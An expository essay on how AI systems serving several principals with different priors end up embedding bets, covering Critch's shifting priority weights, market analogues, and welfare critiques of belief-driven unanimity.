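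### Paying extra for the right to resell

A is always more optimistic than B about the supplier, so A would buy the tickets and keep them. But if different traders are the most optimistic at different times, an asset's price can be higher than anyone thinks it is worth to keep. Harrison and Kreps (1978) study such a market in *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*.

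In a simple numerical version, a share pays a dividend of either $1 or nothing each period. Two groups of traders see the same dividends but have different fixed beliefs about what comes next. After a period with no dividend, the first group gives a 1/2 chance of one next period and the second group gives 1/3. After a period with a dividend, the first group gives 1/3 and the second gives 3/4. Both count $1 next period as worth 75 cents now. These are the resulting values and prices:

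| | After no dividend | After a dividend |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to the first group if held forever | $1.33 | $1.22 |
| Worth to the second group if held forever | $1.45 | $1.91 |
| Market price | $1.85 | $2.08 |

After a period with no dividend, the first group is more hopeful about the next period and buys the share for $1.85. That is 52 cents more than the share would be worth to it if it could never sell. It pays the extra because, if a dividend comes, it can collect the dollar and sell the share to the second group for $2.08. With the right to resell, it values the share at 0.75 × (1/2 × 1.85 + 1/2 × (1 + 2.08)) = 1.85, which is the price it pays. The second group pays extra after a dividend for the same kind of reason.

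The example assumes that each group has enough money to buy all the shares, and that nobody can sell shares they don't own. If they could, pessimists could push the price down by selling. The example also requires different priors, since Tirole shows that if traders have a common prior and plan fully for the future, the right to resell adds nothing to the price.

AI agents that trade every few seconds would have many chances to pass an asset back and forth like this. If every agent in a market ran the same model with the same prior, the premium should disappear, but a market split between two developers' models might keep it. The premium might also shrink with time. The two groups in the example never learn, but if experience brought their forecasts together, neither would have a reason to pay extra. However, new assets keep arriving, and traders have had little chance to learn about those.

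### Contracts that contain bets

Agents can also bet through an ordinary contract, where the bet is harder to spot. Suppose B is negotiating with the supplier's sales agent, which gives the supplier an 80% chance of being reliable. Assume a reliable supplier always delivers on time and an unreliable one always delivers late. The sales agent offers to pay B's company $100 if the delivery is late, in return for a $45 increase in the price. The sales agent expects to gain 45 − 20 = $25, and B expects to gain 69 − 45 = $24. These are the same gains as on a hundred of the original tickets.

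Eliaz and Spiegler (2009), in *Bargaining over Bets*, examine how much of the apparent gain from betting two parties can obtain when each party's prior is private. The parties disagree about something nobody can verify, such as how reliable a supplier is, so they can't write a contract about it directly. They can instead bet on the outcome of their later dealings, which depends on it. One difficulty is that a buyer can get a better price for a late-delivery clause by pretending to be less worried about delays than it is.

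The parties can also often influence the outcome they are betting on. With the clause in place, a late delivery earns B's company $100. If B can delay the delivery by approving the drawings slowly, and this costs its company only $60, B has a reason to do so. The cost of interfering therefore limits how large a bet the sales agent can safely accept. The clause could also do some good, because it gives the supplier a new reason to deliver on time.

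Late-delivery clauses have ordinary uses, such as insuring a buyer whose factory would stop if a delivery were late, so a person reading the contract may not be able to tell how much of the clause is insurance and how much is a bet. An AI agent that negotiates thousands of contracts could build up a large position on the reliability of suppliers without placing an explicit bet. To find that position, the agent's company would have to add up how much it would win or lose across all the contracts if suppliers turned out to be less reliable than the agent thinks.

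## Pareto-optimal joint policies when priors differ

Two companies that own an AI system together need a joint policy, a rule for what the system will do after every possible history of observations and actions. This gives them many more chances to bet than a late-delivery clause, which settles what happens after only one event. If their priors differ, they may have to take some of those chances to reach a Pareto-optimal policy. The system then gives more priority to the company whose beliefs better predicted what the system observed.

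### Harsanyi's fixed weights

The usual method for serving several principals comes from Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Suppose a group and each of its members judge uncertain prospects by expected utility, and the group prefers one prospect to another whenever all its members do. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

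For a shared machine with two principals, Alice and Bob, this means maximising the expected value of

w_A U_A + w_B U_B

where U_A and U_B are their utilities and w_A and w_B are fixed weights. If Alice's weight is twice Bob's, a benefit to Alice counts double on the first day and still counts double ten years later, whatever the machine has seen. Alice and Bob would only have to negotiate over the weights.

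Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone gives the same probabilities to the possible results of each choice. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) dropped this assumption and found that fixed weights no longer work in general. Critch was concerned that if two countries can't agree on a policy for a shared AI system, each may build its own, and the race to finish first will leave both with less time to make their systems safe. A joint policy that looks better to both countries makes sharing more attractive.

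### A bet on the colour of a cake

Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell developed the result further in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017). In their example, a robot has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half a cake and 0 from none. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will be red and a 10% chance that it will be green, while Bob's probabilities are the reverse. All of this is common knowledge, and they choose the robot's policy before anyone sees the cake.

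If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. But suppose it gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice then expects (0.9 × 30) + (0.1 × 0) = 27, and Bob expects (0.1 × 0) + (0.9 × 30) = 27. Both prefer this policy, although each expects the other to go without cake. (Whether that makes it a real gain is a separate question.)

A robot with fixed weights can't follow this policy. Let r be Alice's weight and 1 − r Bob's. Once the robot has seen the cake, it compares three numbers: 30r for giving Alice the whole cake, 20 for splitting it, and 30(1 − r) for giving it all to Bob. None of them depends on the colour. The robot gives Alice the whole cake if r is above 2/3, gives it to Bob if r is below 1/3, and splits it if r is in between.

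With fixed weights, the robot can base its choice on the cake's colour only when two options tie. At r = 2/3, giving Alice the whole cake and splitting it both score 20. If the robot gives Alice a red cake and splits a green one, Alice expects 29 but Bob expects only 18, and no way of breaking the tie gives Bob more than 20. The tie at r = 1/3 likewise limits Alice to 20. So no fixed weights can give both of them 27.

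Better beliefs about the colour wouldn't help the robot, because it sees the cake before it acts. At that point everyone agrees about what each action will do. The colour matters only because of what Alice and Bob believed when they chose the policy.

### Why the weights have to move

The general proof starts by writing each principal's outlook as a separate decision problem, called a partially observable Markov decision process. Alice's contains the states the world might be in, how likely she thinks each state is to follow another after each action, how likely she thinks each observation is in each state, and her utility for every complete sequence of states. Bob's can differ in all of these. The two problems only need to have the same possible actions, observations and number of time steps, so that any policy for one is also a policy for the other.

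Each policy then corresponds to a point whose coordinates are Alice's expected utility under her beliefs and Bob's under his. The machine can choose between two policies at random at the start and follow the chosen one to the end. Varying the probabilities of this choice gives every point on the line segment between the two policies' points, so the attainable points form a convex set.

The Pareto-optimal policies lie on the upper right edge of this shape. At any point on that edge, one can draw a straight line that touches the shape without cutting into it. The slope of the line gives two weights for which the policy maximises

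w_A × (Alice's expected utility) + w_B × (Bob's expected utility)

For the cake, the edge has five corners:

| Red cake | Green cake | Alice expects | Bob expects | Alice's initial weight divided by Bob's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 | Below 1/18 |
| Split | All to Bob | 18 | 29 | 1/18 to 2/9 |
| All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 | 2/9 to 4.5 |
| All to Alice | Split | 29 | 18 | 4.5 to 18 |
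| All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 | Above 18 |

Always splitting the cake gives 20 each, which is a point inside the shape, so no initial weights lead to that policy.

Conversely, any policy that maximises the weighted sum is Pareto-optimal, as long as both weights are above zero. If Bob's weight were zero, the machine could throw away his share even when this did nothing for Alice. (Critch's first paper allows this, because it counts a policy as Pareto-optimal unless some other policy is better for both.)

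So far the weights look like Harsanyi's, but they apply to the choice of a whole policy before any observations. To work out what that policy does later, Critch imagines a hidden coin that lands on Alice's side with probability w_A and on Bob's with probability w_B, where the weights add up to 1. If it lands on Alice's side, the world works as Alice believes and the machine's task is to maximise her utility, and likewise for Bob. The machine's expected utility in this imaginary problem is the weighted sum above. A policy therefore maximises the sum if and only if it is optimal for a single agent that doesn't know how the coin landed.

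Such an agent uses Bayes' rule to learn about the coin. After a history h, its odds that the coin landed on Alice's side are w_A P_A(h) to w_B P_B(h). Here P_A(h) is the probability that Alice gave to the observations in h, given the actions the machine took, and P_B(h) is Bob's. A single agent's best plan must also be the best plan from every point it might reach. So after each history, the machine must choose an action that maximises

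w_A P_A(h) × E_A + w_B P_B(h) × E_B

where E_A is the utility Alice would expect after that history and action if the machine kept to its policy from then on, and E_B is the same for Bob. This is Critch's recursion. Apart from the complication about zero weights, a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it meets this condition after every history for some pair of initial weights.

Alice's priority weight is now w_A P_A(h), so each observation multiplies it by the probability she gave to that observation. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, each observation multiplies both weights by the same number, so their ratio never changes. The policy then maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their expected utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

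In the cake example, equal initial weights become 9 to 1 in Alice's favour if the cake is red. Giving her the whole cake then scores 9 × 30 = 270, splitting it scores (9 × 20) + (1 × 20) = 200, and giving it all to Bob scores 1 × 30 = 30.

The imaginary coin decides both who is right about the world and whose utility is the correct one to pursue, and it picks the same person, Alice or Bob, for both. Critch suggests that a person unknowingly following such a policy might feel that observing the world was answering moral questions.

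The supplier example works the same way. Suppose the companies that A and B buy for share an ordering system with equal initial weights, and each company trusts its own agent's probabilities. A gave a clean audit report a probability of 0.25 and B gave it 0.13, so after a clean report A's company has nearly twice the weight of B's. When deciding whether to order, the system doesn't average the agents' posteriors but uses A's, 0.80, to calculate the expected gain for A's company and B's, 0.31, for B's company.

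Only predictions about the system's observations affect the weights. If A and B had assigned the same probability to a clean report and disagreed only about what it meant, the report would not have changed the weights.

### How quickly one principal takes over

Suppose the robot divides a new cake every day, and Alice and Bob each keep their original probabilities for every cake, regardless of the colors of previous cakes. Each red cake multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by nine, and each green one divides it by nine. If their weights start equal, the ratio is 729 to 1 after three red cakes in a row.

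The robot gives the whole cake to whoever has more than twice the other's weight, so Bob then has to wait for several green cakes before he gets anything. If the next four cakes are green, Alice gets the first two, they split the third, and Bob gets the fourth.

Bob agrees to this policy because he thinks such a run of bad luck is very unlikely. He assigns only a 1 in 729 chance to Alice's relative weight ever reaching 729 times its initial value. Alice thinks the same about Bob's relative weight. In general, each principal assigns a chance of at most 1 in K to the other's relative weight ever growing by a factor of K.

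If 70% of the cakes are actually red, about seven cakes in every ten multiply the ratio by nine and three divide it by nine. After ten cakes, the ratio is typically 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1.

The long-run rate at which the principals' relative weights change depends on how far each principal's beliefs are from the truth, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To calculate it, one divides the true probability of each outcome by the principal's probability, takes the logarithm, and averages the results using the true probabilities. On average, each observation adds Bob's divergence minus Alice's to the logarithm of the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's.

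This measure penalises overconfidence. Suppose again that 70% of the cakes are red, but that Bob had said 50% instead of 10%. Alice and Bob would both be wrong by 20 percentage points. But a red cake would multiply Alice's relative weight by only 1.8, while a green one would divide it by 5. In the long run, Bob's relative weight would double about every ten cakes.

If half the cakes are red on average, the original Alice and Bob are equally wrong, but they rarely share control equally. QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets*, an online lecture about a market with the same mathematics, explains that the logarithm of the ratio then follows a random walk with no drift, so it keeps swinging in both directions and never settles down. After 100 cakes, one colour could easily be ahead by ten, which makes the ratio 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to 1. The robot therefore spends nearly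 all its time giving every cake to the same person, though that person occasionally changes.

These examples assume that Alice and Bob never learn from the cakes. Learning can stop the drift. Once the two agents whose delivery forecasts started at 0.9 and 0.1 have converged, each later delivery multiplies both weights by nearly the same number. If 60% of deliveries are on time, the ratio of the weights settles at about (0.6/0.4)⁸, or 26 to 1 in favour of the optimist. If 80% are on time, it settles at about 65,500 to 1. The agents now make the same forecasts, but the system still gives one of them far more priority because of its early predictions.

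### A robot on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a small machine of this kind in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. It moves one square at a time across a grid called FrozenLake, which has two goals, and it always knows where it is. Principal 1 wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move works as intended. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the ice is slippery, so that each move has a 20% chance of taking the machine to the wrong neighbouring square.

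The researchers computed an approximately optimal policy in advance, using 331 mixtures of the two weights, and then tested the machine on both kinds of ice.

When the ice wasn't slippery, the machine first headed for goal 2 in the top right corner. Principal 1 had given each successful move a probability of 1 and Principal 2 had given it 0.8, so each success multiplied Principal 2's relative weight by 0.8. After eight successes, this weight had fallen to 0.8⁸ (about 0.17) of its initial value. At frame 9, the machine turned and went to goal 1.

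On slippery ice, the machine slipped on its first move. Principal 1 had given slips a probability of zero, so its weight fell to zero and could never recover, and the machine went to goal 2. Principal 1 would have done better to give slips a 1% chance. The first slip would then have divided its relative weight by 20, and about fourteen successful moves would have restored it.

Desai and colleagues also tracked how the losing principal's view of its prospects changed during the journey, because a principal that expects nothing more from the machine may be tempted to end the cooperation. At each step, they simulated the rest of the journey 100 times using the losing principal's beliefs. On the ice that wasn't slippery, Principal 2 thought it had a good chance of success until frame 9, when the machine turned and Principal 2's estimate began to fall sharply. On the slippery ice, Principal 1's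 estimate collapsed as soon as the machine slipped.

The theorem already has a proof, so the experiment mainly illustrates it. NeurIPS (2018), which accepted the paper, published the referees' reports. One referee wanted more experiments, including some in which the machine can't observe everything, a case the theory covers but FrozenLake doesn't. Another objected to the term "reinforcement learning", because the machine starts with both principals' models and plans from them instead of learning from rewards.

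### Insurers and traders

Economists had already found much the same rule in work on insurance and financial markets. Borch (1962), in *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*, studied how insurance companies can share their risks. When the companies can divide money in any proportion, a Pareto-optimal arrangement must satisfy a condition in each state: the value of an extra dollar to a company, multiplied by that company's weight, is the same for every company. Otherwise, moving a dollar from one company to another would increase the weighted sum of the companies' utilities. If the companies have different beliefs, each company's value must also be multiplied by the probability it gave to that state.

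Suppose the robot divides $100 instead of the cake, and Alice and Bob would each be as unhappy to see their money halved as happy to see it doubled. With equal initial weights, the robot pays Alice $90 and Bob $10 if the cake is red, and the reverse if it is green. They still bet, but neither stakes everything, because they both dislike risk. If they had the same beliefs, each would get $50 whatever the colour.

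Robert Wilson developed this theory in the 1960s for groups whose members may have different beliefs, which he called syndicates. *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy* (1967) describes a special case with a sequence of decisions. The group acts like one person whose probabilities and attitude to risk combine those of its members. In *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (1983), Amershi and Stoeckenius corrected Wilson's main result. They showed that a group with different beliefs can form a syndicate if each member's share is a linear function of the total payoff, but that this condition isn't always necessary.

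An agent with one set of beliefs about the cake's colour and one utility that ignored the colour would have no reason to prefer giving a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, as the cake-dividing robot does. Critch's coin makes the robot look like a single agent only because the coin links the choice of utility to the choice of beliefs.

In a financial market, wealth plays the role of the priority weights. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) find that which traders survive in the long run in any Pareto-optimal allocation depends only on their beliefs and patience. Traders reach such an allocation if there is a market for a claim on every possible event.

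Another of their papers, *The Market Organism* (2006), includes a simple example in which traders are equally patient and have the same attitude to risk as Alice and Bob do with the $100. After each event, a trader's new share of the total wealth is its old share times the probability it gave to that event, rescaled so that all the shares add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule with wealth in place of belief. Market prices are the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth. They match the forecasts of a Bayesian who started out unsure which trader was right, just as the machine in Critch's proof is unsure about the coin.

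This process can reward the best forecaster without producing a better forecast. Suppose the true chance of a red cake is 50%, Alice says 60% and Bob says 45%. If they start with equal wealth, the market's forecast is 52.5%, closer to the truth than either of theirs. But Bob is less wrong than Alice, so he eventually owns nearly everything and the forecast moves to 45%. As *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* explains, selecting the most accurate trader loses the accuracy gained when opposite errors cancel out. A joint policy would likewise come to serve Bob almost exclusively, even though his predictions never improved.

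Patience can also make up for poor predictions. Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index, which is the logarithm of its discount factor minus the divergence of its beliefs from the truth. A discount factor of 0.95 means that a benefit next period counts for 95% as much as the same benefit now. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes. For example, a trader with perfect beliefs and a discount factor of 0.95 has an index of −0.051, so it eventually vanishes if another trader has a divergence of 0.02 and a discount factor of 0.98, which give an index of −0.040. Similarly, an impatient principal would trade later control of a shared machine for benefits now.

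The long-run results can fail when traders can't bet on every event. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, an overoptimistic trader saves so much that it comes to dominate the market. A shared machine comes closer to allowing bets on every event, because its policy can depend on anything it observes.

### What Alice and Bob must settle first

Critch's theorem assumes that Alice and Bob have common knowledge of each other's beliefs when they choose the policy, and that neither wants to revise their own beliefs. Critch suggests that if Bob has made observations that Alice hasn't seen, she might give up some of her initial weight in return for his information, but leaves the design of such a trade to future work.

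The outcome also depends on whether the principals report their beliefs honestly. One of the NeurIPS referees thought that the recursion might prevent cheating, because a principal gains from supplying a model that predicts well. But in the cake example, Alice can gain by misreporting. Suppose the initial weights are equal and Bob is honest, but Alice claims to think that red and green are equally likely. If the cake is red, her weight becomes five times Bob's, so she still gets all of it. If it is green, the ratio of her weight to Bob's is 5 to 9, and the robot splits the cake because Bob has less than twice her weight. By their true beliefs, Alice now expects 29 instead of 27, and Bob expects 18. If both claim to be unsure about the colour, the robot splits every cake and each gets 20, so they lose all the expected gain from the bet.

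The policy must also bind both principals. Once the cake turns out to be red, Bob knows he will get nothing, so he has a reason to break the deal if he can. The theorem does not account for any control the principals keep once the machine is running. It also treats the machine as separate from its environment, although other parties might copy or simulate a real AI system.

Without random choices, there can be Pareto-optimal options that no pair of weights selects. Suppose the robot must give Alice a prize worth 30 to her, give Bob one worth 30 to him, or give each of them something worth 14. The last option is Pareto-optimal, but no pair of weights selects it. If the robot can toss a coin to decide who gets the prize, Alice and Bob each expect 15 from the toss, so the option worth 14 is no longer Pareto-optimal.

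Even when all these assumptions hold, Alice and Bob have to choose the initial weights. All five policies in the table are Pareto-optimal, including the two that give one person every cake. Equal weights aren't automatically fair, because the scale of a utility is arbitrary. If Bob multiplied all his utilities by ten, his preferences would be the same, but with equal weights the robot would now split a red cake and give him all of a green one.

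More than one policy may also be optimal for the same weights. If Alice's initial weight is exactly 4.5 times Bob's, the robot can follow either the policy that gives each of them 27 or the one that gives Alice 29 and Bob 18. If Bob could get 20 without the robot, he would accept only the first. Critch suggests slightly adjusting the utilities so that the edge of the shape is curved and each pair of weights leads to a single point. That would make it easier to aim for a particular outcome, but Alice and Bob would still have to agree on one.

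In a market, prices determine the initial weights. *Problems in the Economic Theory of Insurance* describes how a single Pareto-optimal arrangement results when everyone trades at equilibrium prices within a budget. In an example from QuantEcon, two traders divide a fixed total income each period. The first trader expects its income to average 1/2 of the total, but the second expects the first trader's income to average 5/7. The second trader's optimism makes claims on that income more valuable, so the first trader gets an initial weight of 0.59.

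Two countries that want to build an AI system together have no such prices, so they would have to bargain over the weights. They might not want a Pareto-optimal policy. Another NeurIPS referee pointed out that people often prefer a fair arrangement to a Pareto-optimal one that favours someone else.

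## Whether gains that rest on different beliefs are real gains

If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each of them expects a utility of 27, compared with 20 from an even split. But whatever the colour, one of them will get 30 and the other 0. Their total will be 30, compared with 40 from an even split.

Let p be the probability that the cake is red. Alice gains from the bet in expectation only if 30p is more than 20, so p must be above 2/3. Bob gains only if 30(1 − p) is more than 20, so p must be below 1/3. They can't both be right. If p is 1/2, both are wrong, and each has swapped a certain 20 for an expected 15.

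Economists usually assume that a trade both parties want makes both better off. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler question this in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2013) by comparing two trades. In the first, two people have an apple and a banana each. One likes apples twice as much as bananas and the other likes bananas twice as much as apples, so they swap. In the second, two people each bet a dollar on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. One gives this a probability of 2/3 and the other 1/3. The mathematics is the same, with "a dollar if oil is expensive" and "a dollar if oil is cheap" in place of the fruit. But after the swap both people have the fruit they prefer, while after the bet one has two dollars and the other has nothing. Both people wanted the bet only because their beliefs differed, and beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong.

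Someone who thinks probabilities are as personal as tastes will reject this distinction. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler take a middle position. They know of no objective way to measure the probability of expensive oil, but they think it makes sense for people to argue about it and try to persuade each other. In the cake example, one can object to the bet without deciding whose probability is right, because the total is 30 under every probability.

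It can be hard to tell from outside which kind of trade is taking place. If Alice enjoyed red cake far more than green, she might want the same policy while giving red a probability of only 1/2, and her gain would be real. Pivato and Tchouante (2022) point out in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* that it is unclear how to infer people's probabilities from their choices when their utilities depend on the state.

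### Agreeing for opposite reasons

The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin used the term "spurious unanimity" for this kind of agreement, in which people want the same thing for conflicting reasons. His article *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997) gives the example of a poor, traditional country where everyone wants to build a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some people expect the bridge to bring in so many foreign goods that the old way of life will end, and they welcome that. The rest expect only a little more convenience, and they support the bridge because they think the old way of life will survive.

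Mongin thinks an international organisation should not pay for the bridge just because everyone wants it. An outside observer needs a reason to favour the bridge, and a bare preference isn't one. The observer therefore has to look at people's reasons, which contradict each other. The bridge may still be a good idea, but the observer can't know that without deciding who is right.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel, though either can back out. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting, and −5 to losing, which is fatal. A gentleman with a probability q of winning has an expected utility of q − 5(1 − q), so he wants to fight only if q is above 5/6, or about 83%. Each believes he has at least an 85% chance of winning, so both prefer the duel. Under any single belief about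 who will win, their expected utilities from the duel add up to −4, compared with 0 if they don't fight.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler say only that society shouldn't use the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel, not that anyone should stop it.

Even a small difference in beliefs can create such cases. Suppose A gives the supplier an 80% chance of being reliable, B gives it 79%, and both agree that a lottery pays out 63% of the time. A then gives "reliable supplier and winning lottery" a probability of 50.4%, and B gives it 49.8%. If A and B want opposite results, both will prefer that A gets its way if this event happens and B gets its way if it doesn't, rather than the reverse. Mongin shows that in Savage's theory, such events exist whenever two people have different probabilities.

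Mongin extends the objection to cases without any uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants only the first effect and the other only the second, but each thinks the bridge is worth having on balance. Mongin says their agreement still isn't compelling. This seems to go too far, at least if the aim is to give people what they want, because nobody will be disappointed when the bridge opens. With the cake, everyone can see in advance that someone will be disappointed.

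### Why a group can't combine beliefs and values separately

Alice and Bob could try to avoid spurious gains by forming a joint opinion about the colour, agreeing separately on how much each person's utility counts, and then maximising expected utility. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, prove that this can't always give a Pareto-optimal result, judged by each person's own beliefs. They assume that the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, that its values depend only on its members' values, and that it adopts any belief that all its members share. Under these assumptions, a procedure guarantees Pareto optimality only if it always takes the group's beliefs from the same member.

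Mongin proved a related theorem in 1995. He assumed that the group and its members satisfy Savage's axioms, and that the group prefers one option to another whenever every member does. Under some technical conditions, the group must then copy one member's probabilities or one member's utilities. If the group must also prefer one option to another when some members do and the rest are indifferent, no procedure meets all the requirements.

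Suppose Alice and Bob prefer different outcomes, and Alice gives some event a probability of 0.51 while Bob gives it 0.20. Both would rather have a deal that gives Alice's outcome if the event happens and Bob's if it doesn't than the reverse deal. A group that shares this preference must either think the event more likely than not and prefer Alice's outcome, or think it less likely than not and prefer Bob's, so it has to side with the same person on both the facts and the values.

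If the group sides with Alice, it must give a probability above 1/2 to every event that Alice puts above 1/2 and Bob puts below. The average of their probabilities fails this requirement, since it gives this event less than 0.36. Giving Bob's opinion less weight doesn't solve the problem, because Alice will put some other event just above 1/2 that the mixture puts below. So the group has to use Alice's probabilities.

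If the group adopts Alice's probabilities, it has trouble giving any weight to Bob's utility. By those probabilities, the cake bet is worth 27 to Alice and 3 to Bob, so the group prefers it to an even split only if Alice has more than 71% of the weight. Now suppose Alice gets the cake only if it is red and a lottery with a 75% chance pays out, and Bob gets it otherwise. Alice expects 20.25 and Bob, by his own probabilities, expects 27.75, so both still prefer the bet to the split. But by Alice's probabilities Bob expects only 9.75, so the group agrees with them only if Alice has at least about 98% of the weight. Slightly lowering the lottery's chance of paying out pushes this closer to 100%.

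Mongin and Pivato (2016), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, describe the conflict as a choice about when a society respects unanimity. It can follow what everyone prefers before the uncertainty is resolved, or it can follow what everyone prefers among the final results and weigh those results by its own probabilities. It can do both if everyone agrees on the probabilities, but in general it has to choose if they disagree.

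Critch's recursion respects unanimity before the cake arrives. It avoids the impossibility theorems because it pairs Alice's utility with her own beliefs and Bob's with his, without ever forming a single group belief. Pivato and Tchouante report that the economists Darrell Duffie and Yves Sprumont also reject weakening unanimity to aggregate beliefs and utilities separately. Under Sprumont's approach, however, the group no longer acts like a single expected-utility maximiser. According to Mongin, most writers would rather give up unanimity. A shared machine doesn't obviously need to be rational in this sense, but its owners may reasonably want it to act on one view of what is likely to happen.

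### Weaker forms of unanimity

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler propose that unanimity should count only when people agree on the relevant probabilities. They call an option a lottery if everyone gives the same probability to each of its possible results. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, they require society to be indifferent too. The cake bet isn't a lottery in this sense, because Alice and Bob disagree about who will get the cake, so society may reject it.

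They prove that this condition holds exactly when society's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs, with the weights on probabilities adding up to 1. (Ruling out negative weights takes further conditions.) Surprisingly, a condition about agreed probabilities also constrains the probabilities on which people disagree. The proof starts with an event that everyone gives a probability of 1/2. Everyone is then indifferent between a bet that yields x if the event happens and y if it doesn't, and the same bet with x and y swapped. Society must be indifferent as well, even if it prefers x to y, so it too must give the event a probability of 1/2. The rest of the proof extends this to all events.

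If Alice and Bob count equally, society gives red a probability of 1/2. The expected total is then 30 for the bet and 40 for the split, so society prefers the split.

Averaging probabilities also causes a problem, because the result depends on whether A and B average before or after updating. Their priors of 0.5 and 0.1 average 0.30, and updating this on the clean audit report gives 0.63. If A and B update first, their posteriors average only 0.55. Pivato and Tchouante cite a 2021 result by Franz Dietrich that uses geometric averages instead, which makes the order irrelevant. Here the geometric average gives odds of 1 to 3 before the report and 4 to 3 after it, whichever step comes first. One could also keep the ordinary average consistent by shifting weight toward whichever agent predicted the report better, as Critch's recursion does, but applying the new weights only to beliefs.

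A more serious difficulty arises when people have private information. In an example of Mongin's, two people each draw a ball from an urn, look at it and put it back. Suppose one ball in a hundred is white. An observer who has seen neither ball asks each person how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even, counting zero as even. Both say 1%, so any average of their answers is also 1%. But only someone who had drawn a white ball would say 1%, so both balls must be white, and the observer should be certain that the number is even.

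In the published version of *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024), Pivato and Tchouante raise this kind of problem against the 2004 condition, which can force society to follow a shared preference that everyone would drop after pooling what they know. They also argue that choosing society's beliefs is a question about evidence, while deciding how much each person's welfare counts is an ethical question, and that there is no reason for one theorem to answer both. They therefore use a still weaker unanimity condition, which yields a weighted sum of utilities but leaves society's beliefs open.

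Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler don't try to construct a group belief. They ask only whether a particular trade counts as an improvement. On their no-betting criterion, a new arrangement is better than the old one if both of these conditions hold for everyone it affects:

- Each person strictly prefers the new arrangement by their own beliefs.
- There is some single probability distribution under which each of them would still strictly prefer it.

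The second condition doesn't require anyone to actually hold the belief. For example, a computer scientist thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of success but doesn't want to risk her own $1 million. An investor who puts the chance at 30% provides the money in return for half of the $10 million profit the start-up would make if it succeeded. Either belief would make the deal attractive to both of them. No belief would make the cake bet attractive to both sides, because p would have to be both above 2/3 and below 1/3.

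The second condition has an equivalent form that doesn't involve beliefs. For every way of weighting the people affected, the weighted sum of their utilities must be higher under the new arrangement in at least one state. The cake bet fails because, with equal weights, it lowers the sum from 40 to 30 whether the cake is red or green. A regulator, or a mediator between two countries, could therefore check the condition without knowing anyone's true beliefs, though they would need to know the utilities.

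One weakness is that the parties can satisfy the second condition with a meaningless clause. Suppose Alice and Bob both think a blue cake is impossible. They add a promise that if the cake is blue, the robot will bake each of them an extra one. Both now gain under the belief that the cake will be blue, so the bet passes. Allowing only beliefs that lie between the parties' own would prevent this. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler prefer not to add that restriction, because if at least one party must be wrong, both might be wrong.

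Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong limit the beliefs in this way in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (2014). They call a belief reasonable if it is a weighted average of the parties' beliefs, which in the cake example means any p from 0.1 to 0.9. They then take each reasonable belief in turn and use it to evaluate everyone's utility. An arrangement is belief-neutral inefficient if, under every reasonable belief, some alternative would make someone better off and nobody worse off. The alternative can differ between beliefs. An arrangement is belief-neutral efficient if there is no such alternative under any reasonable belief.

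One example is a bet between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, about whether a pillow had a natural filling. Joe was 90% sure that it did, and Bob was 90% sure that it didn't. They bet $100, but they had to cut the pillow open to find out, and the winner would pay $50 for a new one. Each expected to make $35, but together they were sure to lose $50, whichever of them was right.

The cake bet is also belief-neutral inefficient. If p is 0.9, it gives Alice 27 and Bob 3. The robot could instead ignore the colour and give Alice the whole cake with probability 80% and split it otherwise, giving them 28 and 4. If p is 1/2, always splitting is better for both, and there is a similar alternative for every other reasonable belief. The even split is belief-neutral efficient.

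This point is stronger than the one about totals, because the totals of 30 and 40 assume that a unit of Alice's utility is worth the same as a unit of Bob's. If Alice's utilities were all ten times larger, then under her belief the total would be 273 with the bet and 220 with the split. The alternatives just described are better for each person separately, so their advantage doesn't depend on how one compares Alice's utility with Bob's.

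The no-betting criterion doesn't rank the split above the bet, since Alice and Bob both prefer the bet. Brunnermeier and colleagues can condemn the bet because they ignore what people prefer under their own beliefs. They justify this by assuming that a planner knows some of the beliefs are distorted, for example by overconfidence, and they deliberately exclude cases where people merely have different priors. Applying their criterion to Alice and Bob therefore requires a further argument that different priors should be treated like distorted beliefs.

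It also often gives no answer. Suppose that Bob Wilson had been 90% sure the pillow was poisonous, and that getting rid of a poisonous pillow was worth $100. Cutting it open would then lose $35 on average by Joe's belief and gain $85 by Bob's. Countries that share an AI system may well disagree in this way, for instance about whether a planned use is dangerous.

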